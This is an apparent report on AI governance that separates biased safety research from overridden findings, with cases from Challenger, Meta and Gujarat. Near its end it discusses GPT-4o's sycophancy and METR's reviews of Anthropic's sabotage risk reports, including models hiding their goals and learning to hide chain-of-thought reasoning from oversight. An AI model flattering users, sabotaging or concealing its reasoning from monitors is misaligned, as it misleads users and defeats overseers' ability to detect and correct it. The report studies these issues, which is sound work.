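# Remedies for biased safety findings and for overridden ones in AI governance

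## What findings capture and decision capture are

AI safety research is the study of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. AI companies do a large share of this research themselves, as Hiscott notes in *Smokescreen* (2025), often on models they intend to sell. A worrying result can delay a product or make it costlier to run, and the same company decides whether to release the model. The company's influence can therefore bias what the researchers find, and even when the findings are sound, the company can ignore them.

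In this report, *findings capture* means that company interests bias research, and *decision capture* means that they override sound research. The literature has no settled names for these failures. People who work on AI governance (the laws, institutions and company rules that steer AI development) have proposed many remedies for company influence, such as independent replication, outside access to models, stronger boards, disclosure laws and protection for whistleblowers. Which of them helps depends a good deal on which failure has occurred. For example, replication by a second laboratory can correct a wrong result, but it cannot make a company act on sound findings.

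### From question to decision

A *finding* is a claim, based on tests or other evidence, about a model's capabilities, behaviour or risks. A *decision* is a company's choice to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or to change its own safety rules. Several steps lie between a finding and a decision, and different people control them.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most powerful general AI models. California's SB 53, a law on such companies, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer's safety team first chooses a question, such as whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The team then designs a test, deciding who takes part, which version of the model they use, how long they get and what score would count as alarming. Someone runs the test and writes up the result. Reviewers inside the company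 compare the write-up with the company's *safety framework*, its published rules for which test results trigger which safeguards, and recommend a course of action to the executives, who decide. The board of directors, which can replace the chief executive, may examine the decision beforehand or learn of it afterwards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's version of the last few steps. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the level and type of safeguards for a model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise release or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. However,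 a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and passed the duties to other groups. In any case, the people who assess the evidence do not make the final decision, which is normal in a company but makes decision capture possible.

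Outsiders can take part too. An *external evaluator* is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, usually on the developer's terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes custom contracts that are rarely public, and developers with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A regulator, the public authority that enforces the law, has powers that an evaluator lacks but often knows much less about the model than the company does.

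### The two definitions

Findings capture occurs when company interests bias the questions, measurements, conclusions or reporting of safety research. The ideas behind this definition predate the AI industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) collects them under headings such as design bias, selective publishing, selective funding and the burying of internal research, with cases from tobacco, oil and especially social media.

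Their most instructive example compares the statistical standards used in two areas of research on Facebook. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, published work on the platform's benefits for well-being in which they counted a result as significant at p < 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, so 0.1 is a lenient standard.) Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard and corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One outcome was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers deemed the effect not significant. By the standard of the well-being study, the same result would have counted as evidence that the platform changed how people voted. Correcting for multiple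 comparisons is good practice, and nobody falsified anything, but the problem is that harms had to meet a stricter standard than benefits.

Bias can also enter earlier, in the choice of what to measure. When Twitter, now X, studied whether fact-checking notes by its users could slow misinformation, the researchers measured the drop in engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was over. Bias can also enter later, when a company publishes the studies that favor its product and withholds the others. A company can even skew the literature by funding honest scientists whose methods happen to favor it. Research funded by drug manufacturers routinely reports higher effectiveness.

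The evidence is thinner for frontier AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a preprint, claims that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. This is plausible given the incentives, but hard to verify because it is a claim about motive. Hiscott points to reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark and released a different one. The benchmark measured capability rather than safety, but the same trick would work on a safety test.

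Decision capture occurs when company interests override sound safety findings. A finding can be sound without being certain, provided that the evidence supports it and its uncertainty is stated candidly. A release against a safety team's advice is not always capture, since executives may have better evidence or may judge in good faith that the public benefit outweighs a modest risk. It is capture when the company's own interest, such as a launch date or a large customer, tips the decision. A *suppressed finding*, a sound result that someone keeps from the people who could act on it, has features of both findings capture and decision capture.

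### One dangerous model, two failures

In an invented case, a developer has trained a model that really does help with biological weapons. In a supervised planning exercise, 20% of untrained people succeed without the model and 50% with it. The developer's safety framework requires it to add stronger safeguards before release if the rise is statistically significant.

In the first version of the story, launch is six weeks away and the product managers want a quick answer. The safety team gets a budget for twenty volunteers, ten with the model and ten without. Five succeed with it and two without, exactly in line with the true rates. But the standard test for small samples, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.35: a gap at least this wide would turn up by luck about a third of the time even if the model made no difference. The team reports "no significant uplift", which is true.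 The reviewers find no trigger, the executives approve the release, and the board has no reason to object. Everybody after the test has followed the rules. The test was too small to detect the danger, and commercial pressure made it small. (If the team had simply not known better, the result would mislead just as badly, but it would be poor science and not capture.)

A small sample is only one way to bias a safety finding. The team could also give volunteers an afternoon when a real attacker would have months. Or it could test a version of the model that refuses most biology questions, even though determined users can get around the refusals.

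In the second version, the team recruits a hundred people for each group. Fifty succeed with the model and twenty without it. The proportions have not changed, but the p-value is now far below 0.001, and the team reports that the result meets the framework's trigger. The reviewers recommend stronger safeguards, which would take two months to build. A competitor plans to launch in three weeks. The executives thank the safety team, say the test conditions were artificial, and ship the model unchanged on the original date. The research is sound. Another team running the same test would probably get much the same result, and the executives could disregard that too.

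The public ends up with the same model under either failure. Outsiders can seldom tell which one occurred because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the developer softened or withheld a negative result.

### An overridden warning: Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and make them seal more slowly. The seals had been at 53°F on the coldest launch so far, and the forecast for the morning was about 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F.

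According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then disputed the reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, a senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final review without the engineers, and Thiokol then recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers "in order to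 accommodate a major customer".

The engineers' data were thin. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so Thiokol's managers had some reason to call the data inconclusive. But the engineers were right about their central point, that a launch below 53°F lay outside all their flight experience. The burden of proof shifted that evening. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but this time found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work, which it could not do. An AI developer that will delay a release only on proof of harm has shifted the burden of proof in the same way.

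Challenger is only partly a case of decision capture, however. Thiokol's managers overrode the warning, but Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves. The most senior launch officials also never learned of the objection, because the managers at Marshall considered the matter resolved and did not report it to them. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known.

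### How regulatory capture differs

The word "capture" comes from *regulatory capture*, an older idea about government. George Stigler, who formalized the theory, held that as a rule industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Regulatory capture concerns what a government does, while findings capture concerns a piece of research and decision capture concerns a choice inside a company. Either of these could happen even if the regulator were incorruptible or there were no regulator at all.

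In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how the AI industry influences US policy. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned six channels of influence.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
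| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, jobs and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information about AI systems, or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Trade on technical reputation and social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

These counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts thought important before any rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the United States. They do not measure how well each channel works. Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured US policy, and most worried about weak or absent rules rather than rules that shut out competitors. Lobbying can succeed without influencing any safety tests, but academic capture and information management overlap with findings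 capture, because a company that withholds a bad test result both misleads legislators and distorts the research record.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, use the broader category of corporate capture. They divide it into regulatory capture and *epistemic capture*, their term for industry's hold on academic research and the media, and list 27 mechanisms, from political contributions to retaliation against whistleblowers. In 100 news articles they counted 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public discourse or to get round existing law. The count depends heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each article, and before conferring they agreed completely on 21 and had no mechanism in common on 35.

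Epistemic capture is the closest match to findings capture in this work, and the listed mechanisms include the funding of research and studies that lack scientific rigour. Decision capture has no real counterpart, since none of the 27 mechanisms covers a company that ships a product despite a sound result from its own researchers. The nearest mechanism is disregarding, hiding or minimising risks, which Birhane and colleagues class as a way of influencing knowledge and public debate.

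## The argument that each failure needs its own remedy

A company can bias a safety finding or override a sound one, and it seems natural to use a different remedy for each failure. The argument for doing so has four premises.

1. The failures occur at different points. Findings capture happens during the research, and decision capture happens after it.
2. A remedy helps only if it acts where the failure occurs.
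3. Replication (other people repeating a study or re-analysing its evidence) and external access (what outsiders may use and see) act on findings.
4. Board structures, disclosure duties (legal obligations to report risks, incidents or safety practices) and whistleblower protections (legal bars on punishing people who report dangers) act on decisions.

If all four claims are true, biased findings call for replication and access, while overridden findings call for better boards, disclosure duties and whistleblower protections. The claim that the failures occur at different points follows almost directly from the definitions, but the other three are open to challenge. A remedy can have effects far from where it is applied, and dividing remedies into those for findings and those for decisions works badly when a company suppresses a finding or never asks the question.

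### Why the weaker link matters more

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake in choosing a remedy. Let r be the chance that a real danger is correctly reported to the people who decide, and d the chance that they heed a correct report. Then

protection = r × d

where protection is the chance that the company both learns of the danger and acts on it.

If a company's research misses most dangers (r = 0.4) but its executives listen (d = 0.9), protection is 0.36. Better research that raises r to 0.7 would increase protection to 0.63, while a flawless board that raises d to 1.0 would increase it only to 0.40.

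| Starting values | Change | Protection before | Protection after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4, d = 0.9 | r rises to 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| r = 0.4, d = 0.9 | d rises to 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| r = 0.4, d = 0.4 | either one rises to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| r = 0.4, d = 0.4 | both rise to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A small improvement in r raises protection by d times its size, and a small improvement in d raises it by r times its size, so effort helps most when it goes to the lower number. Protection can never exceed that number. If r is 0.4, a board or disclosure law that doesn't change r can't raise protection above 0.4. When both numbers are low, fixing both adds more than three times as much protection as fixing only one, because good research protects more when the company acts on it.

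These figures are invented, and there is no obvious way to measure r or d for a real company. The formula counts only real dangers, so a safety team that called every model dangerous would have a perfect r, but it would raise many false alarms and executives would soon stop listening. The formula treats heeding a report as all or nothing, although a company might add half the recommended safeguards. It also leaves out luck and outside intervention, such as a regulator blocking a release the company would have made. Comparing the gains can guide spending only if raising r by a point costs about as much as raising d by a point.

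The most important assumption is that r and d are independent, meaning that a remedy can change one without changing the other. (Multiplying them is valid even without this assumption, because d is defined as the chance of heeding a correct report.) Suppose r is 0.6 and d is 0.4, so protection is 0.24. A disclosure law raises d to 0.7, which would raise protection to 0.42 if r stayed the same. But the company now fears what it may have to disclose, so it does less research and r falls to 0.3. Protection ends up at 0.21, lower than before the law. Something like this may have happened at Meta.

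### Findings that stayed inside Meta

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), gave the *Wall Street Journal* internal documents about the company's app Instagram. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, the company's researchers had studied Instagram's effects on young users for at least three years and repeatedly found harm, particularly to teenage girls. A 2019 presentation stated that the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Yet in May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had said that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small".

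Much of the research consisted of focus groups, diaries and surveys, which recorded what teenagers believed Instagram did to them but could not prove that they were right. The findings were still good reason to worry. Replication would have done little for the public, who had a greater need to see the existing surveys.

In *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation*, Haugen (2021) said that the company's leadership knew how to make its products safer. She also believed that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was familiar with some of the research, according to KQED's *'Repeatedly Misled the Public'*. If she was right that they knew enough to act, this was decision capture combined with concealment from the public, and the matching argument handles it well, because the executives needed outside pressure and a whistleblower supplied the evidence for it.

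Later evidence fits this argument less well. In July 2023 Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained in an internal chat that company lawyers had removed data from a presentation to top executives. The data concerned teenagers' exposure to content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and the lawyers worried that the executives might later have to testify about it. Fogu wrote that the figures "could change the outcome of the discussion". The Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026) describes how he reviewed the chat on the witness stand in August 2026, when several states took Meta to trial over harm to children. Meta settled during the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

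In her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described four internal documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The lawyers had told researchers to remove passages showing what Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, and had tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client uses it to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

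The order is weaker evidence than it may sound, because Williams found probable cause that Meta had acted on the advice but expressly did not decide whether it had. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the crime-fraud exception for certain Meta documents on the same subject. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, but according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked for a reversal, the court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error. Meta responded to the original ruling by saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

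If lawyers take a result out of the executives' slides, they lower r and leave d unchanged, because executives can't heed a report they never receive. This can happen even if the study is excellent, since r is the product of three chances, namely that someone asks the question, that the study gets the right answer, and that the answer reaches the people who decide. With values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, r is about 0.4. Perfect replication would raise the chance of a right answer to 1.0, but r only to 0.45. A protected channel through which researchers could take results past the lawyers might raise the chance of delivery to 0.9, and r to 0.73. So besides acting on decisions, whistleblower protections can get findings to executives who would otherwise not see them.

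People sometimes disagree about whether a company suppressed a good study or stopped a bad one. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of quitting Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes a filing in which lawyers for US school districts quote internal Meta documents. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff member privately insisted that the result was valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

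Meta's objection has some merit. People in such a study know they have left Facebook, and those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better. An independent team with access to the data, or the means to run a better study, could have done much to settle the question. Replication can therefore help even with a suppressed finding, but only once someone outside the company knows the finding exists.

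Leaks can also make a company less willing to study itself. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told US senators that Haugen's disclosures had prompted Meta to lock down its research. Sattizahn spent more than six years at Meta and was one of six current and former researchers who gave Congress sworn statements and internal documents. He wrote that lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every report he published after the leak. They told him that entire studies could not go ahead because having the data would be "risky" for Meta. After one of his studies found that virtual reality had caused psychological harm, particularly to women, a lawyer told him to remove every existing survey question about emotion or psychological well-being.

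Meta disputes this account. Its spokespeople said that the whistleblowers had stitched examples together to fit a false narrative, that lawyers never edit results, and that the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the number of studies means little if lawyers designed them to avoid evidence of harm.

The Washington order supports him in part, since it describes lawyers giving advice of this kind, but it does not show that Haugen's leak prompted the advice. Meta was by then defending a large group of lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and Williams tied the advice to those. On either explanation, exposure had made knowledge risky for the company, and r and d were not independent. A disclosure duty that covers only the results a company already has would create the same incentive to avoid producing them. A duty to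 run certain tests and report the results would weaken that incentive.

### Questions nobody asked

Replication also fails when there is nothing to replicate. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for neglected topics in 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them corporate and 795 academic. Separately, they searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words related to risks in products already on the market, from medical use to misinformation. They split credit for each paper among institutions according to its authors' affiliations.

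Only 4% of the corporate papers matched any of these risk areas. No corporate or academic paper on how AI influences people's behaviour covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them.

The figure for the universities was only 6%, and academics do not sell chatbots, so commercial pressure to avoid awkward questions cannot be the whole explanation. Academics may lack data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The differences between topics are more revealing. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's total output, adjusted for authorship.

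| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical use | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This is roughly what one would expect if commercial interests shaped the research agenda, since errors annoy paying customers while misinformation mostly hurts other people. But companies gave persuasion and flattery about the same share of their output as universities did. Some topics also had only eight or nine company papers, so a few misclassified papers could change these comparisons.

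The keyword search also misses papers that use different words, and 92 papers had no abstract to search. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's own website, and they left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, where a good deal of safety testing appears. Most importantly, they could count only what companies had published, so a topic may be missing because nobody studied it or because somebody withheld the results.

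The research group's own summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), overstates the result by giving 96% as the share of corporate safety work that stops before a product reaches the market. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety. The group published its code, and it thanks Changbai Li of Oregon State University for finding an error in the first version. Outside checking can catch this sort of mistake because there was a study to check.

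External access helps far more than replication when a question has not been asked, although the matching argument groups the two together. If the chance that anyone asks about a danger is 0.2, r cannot exceed 0.2 however carefully people check existing studies. Access lets outsiders ask the question themselves. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics samples of usage records, accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators subpoena-like powers. Somebody would still have to pay the academics and auditors to investigate.

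An unasked question can also lead to what looks like an overridden warning. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever they said. The AI Disclosures Project, drawing on OpenAI's own account, notes that the company had favoured A/B tests (comparisons of how users respond to two versions) over the misgivings of its expert testers. OpenAI also admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the people deciding had numbers in favour of the update and only impressions against it. A stronger board would have faced the same lopsided evidence. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom the AI Disclosures Project cites, thinks this was an honest technical mistake rather than a commercial one. If so, it was not capture, but a test for sycophancy would have helped just as much.

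### Objections to the matching argument

A remedy for biased research may also restrain executives, because findings put pressure on decisions once they are public. The aftermath of Haugen's leak is good evidence for this. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million, relying heavily on internal documents that whistleblowers and litigation had exposed. In the same week a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about what the company had hidden (AP, *As New Mexico jury finds Meta platforms harm children*, 2026). Meta said it disagreed with both verdicts. In August it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' time on its apps by default.

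But the first verdict came four and a half years after the leak, and the documents had consequences only once courts and state attorneys general acted on them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who raised the alarm inside the company for years, says in WTOP News' *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube validate concerns long raised by parents* (2026) that behaviour changed when an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, "stepped in and required things of the company". Findings affect a company's decisions when somebody with power over it uses them, so better research may change very little where nobody has that power.

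Spillover also runs the other way, since insiders can expose biased studies. Béjar testified in August 2026 that Meta's usual measure of harm, which it calls prevalence, counts only content that violates company policy. He put the true level of harm at 100 to 400 times that measure. Under the matching argument, replication and access are the remedies for findings capture, but here a whistleblower challenged it. His figure is one witness's testimony for the states suing Meta. A whistleblower can show outsiders where to look, but they would need the company's data to check the figure.

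A safer claim, then, is that a remedy helps *most* where the failure occurs. Its effects elsewhere depend on other people, and the lockdown that Sattizahn describes suggests they can be harmful.

A company may have both failures, as Meta again seems to. Besides Béjar's evidence about a misleading measure, the jury heard a complaint about a decision. George Volichenko, a former data scientist, testified that Meta had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers, for fear that teenagers would spend less time on the app. A company with both problems should fix both.

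This objection counts against adopting a single remedy, but the matching argument recommends one for each failure present. With r and d both at 0.4, fixing one gives protection of 0.36 and fixing both gives 0.81. Meta's settlement combines remedies in roughly this way. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), it requires changes to the apps and an independent auditor, with access to staff, raw data and internal documents, to check that Meta carries them out. The auditor's power over Meta is much weaker than its access to information. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the public will probably never see the reports.

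**A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy.** Outsiders can seldom tell a biased test from an ignored one, so advice to match the remedy to the failure may be impossible to follow. The wrong remedy can also do harm beyond the wasted effort. In the invented trial with only twenty volunteers, a more diligent board would have read the same reassuring report and approved the release with more confidence. When a large trial has already shown the danger, a demand for replication gives executives a respectable reason to keep selling the model while they wait.

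The objection is right about the difficulty, but the choice is still not arbitrary. Suppose a policymaker thinks it equally likely that r is 0.4 and d is 0.9, or the reverse, and has the budget to raise the two numbers by a total of 0.3. Spending everything on research gains 0.27 if research is the weaker of the two and 0.04 if it is not, an average of about 0.16. Splitting the money equally gains 0.19 in either case, even though some of the improvement is wasted because the higher number cannot exceed 1.0. On these figures, spending everything on research beats an equal split only if the policymaker is at least about two-thirds sure that research is the problem.

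Finding out which failure occurred would be better still. If outsiders can see a company's internal records, they can check whether the test was too weak or the executives ignored a good one, and then spend the money on the remedy for that failure. In this example, a correct diagnosis raises the gain from 0.19 to 0.27. At Meta, outsiders could not begin to make that diagnosis until insiders leaked documents and courts forced the company to produce more.

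## Independent replication and the question of who pays

Outsiders who suspect that a safety finding is biased can rerun the test, re-analyse the original data, or look for weaknesses in the company's written argument. These checks catch different kinds of bias, but all of them depend on checkers who may have reasons to please the company, especially if it is paying them.

### Repeating, re-analysing and reviewing

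If a university with no commercial stake in the answer exactly repeated the hypothetical twenty-volunteer bioweapons trial, it would have only about a 13% chance of a statistically significant result. If two universities tried, both would miss the danger about three times in four. An exact repeat is good at exposing luck, careless work and fabrication, but it copies any weakness in the design. A hundred volunteers in each group would raise the chance of detecting the danger to about 99%, so people who repeat a safety test need the freedom and money to change it.

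Re-analysis starts from the records of the original test, such as scores, transcripts and notes on who dropped out. It costs less than repeating the test because nobody has to recruit volunteers, and it is the best way to catch a slanted analysis. Someone with the raw data from Meta's studies of Facebook, for instance, could have applied the same statistical standard to the platform's harms as to its benefits. A second analyst can also find outcomes that the researchers measured but did not report, but is limited to the data they collected.

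Reviewers of a written argument usually take the company's data as given and ask whether it supports the conclusion, so their review is not strictly replication. They can spot a weak design if the company describes it, and they are well placed to notice when the company claims more than its results justify.

| Source of bias | Repeating the test | Re-analysing the data | Reviewing the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
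| Luck, or mistakes in running the test | Usually catches it | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A design too weak to find the danger | Only if the new team changes the design | Often | Often, if the company describes the design |
| Lenient statistics or omitted outcomes | Sometimes | Usually catches it | Sometimes |
| A conclusion stronger than the evidence | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually catches it |
| A study that the company never mentioned | No | No | Only if the company answers questions about it candidly |

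The table is based on the assumption of a competent outsider with nothing to gain from either answer. Researchers in medicine and environmental regulation have tested how much that assumption matters.

### Evidence from clinical trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers on the link between sponsorship and the results of drug and device studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of industry-funded ones would. The data were too sparse to tell whether findings on harmful side effects also differed. The estimated ratio was 1.37, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93.

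Company-funded studies were about as good as others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and somewhat better at blinding, which means concealing from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. A reviewer using a standard quality checklist would therefore have passed many of them. Bias can still enter through choices that these checklists mostly miss, such as comparing the product with a weak rival drug or not publishing the results. Part of the gap may not be bias, because companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already expect the product to succeed. However, company-funded studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, and a careful reader can catch that without the raw data.

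Researchers with independent funding can still be biased, since they have careers to advance and favourite theories to defend. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found signs of this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

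Around 2000, researchers began to register their trials on a public website and declare the main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the declared one. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one and claimed success. Trials co-sponsored by a company were no more or less likely to have a positive result.

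This was a comparison over time, not an experiment, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. Still, the drop is very large and suggests that setting the rules of a study in advance can matter at least as much as who funds it. An AI developer's safety framework gives some of the same protection if it sets the score that triggers safeguards before anyone runs the test. It gives much less if the developer can still change the test when a launch date is near.

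### The Gujarat experiment

The closest test of whether changing who picks and pays an auditor changes the findings comes from Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years.

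Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the false reports were mostly due to incentives, not incompetence.

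Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. In the formula's terms, raising r also led to better decisions. But a regulator with the power to punish heavy polluters backed the auditors, and no comparable authority backs most private evaluations of AI models.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about AI. The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. Soot is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Two engineers with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model could sabotage its developer. A back-check on an AI evaluator would therefore detect a falsified score more readily than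 a lenient judgement.

But the pressure on the auditor is much the same. Auditors in Gujarat knew that a factory with a bad result could hire somebody else the next year, and that was enough to influence them even without a bribe or a contract that tied the fee to a pass.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the fullest public example of outsiders checking a frontier developer's written safety argument over time.

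In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its ruling that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about its ability to detect a model that hid its goals.

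Asking questions was at least as useful as reading. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Anthropic at first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

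METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another, which bear on how far that model's abilities could have jumped. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had managed only one interview by the time of publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's, which is mildly reassuring at best.

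By early 2026, the existing tests of autonomous work could no longer rule out dangerous abilities in Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, because it did so well on them. The company relied mainly on a survey instead. It asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

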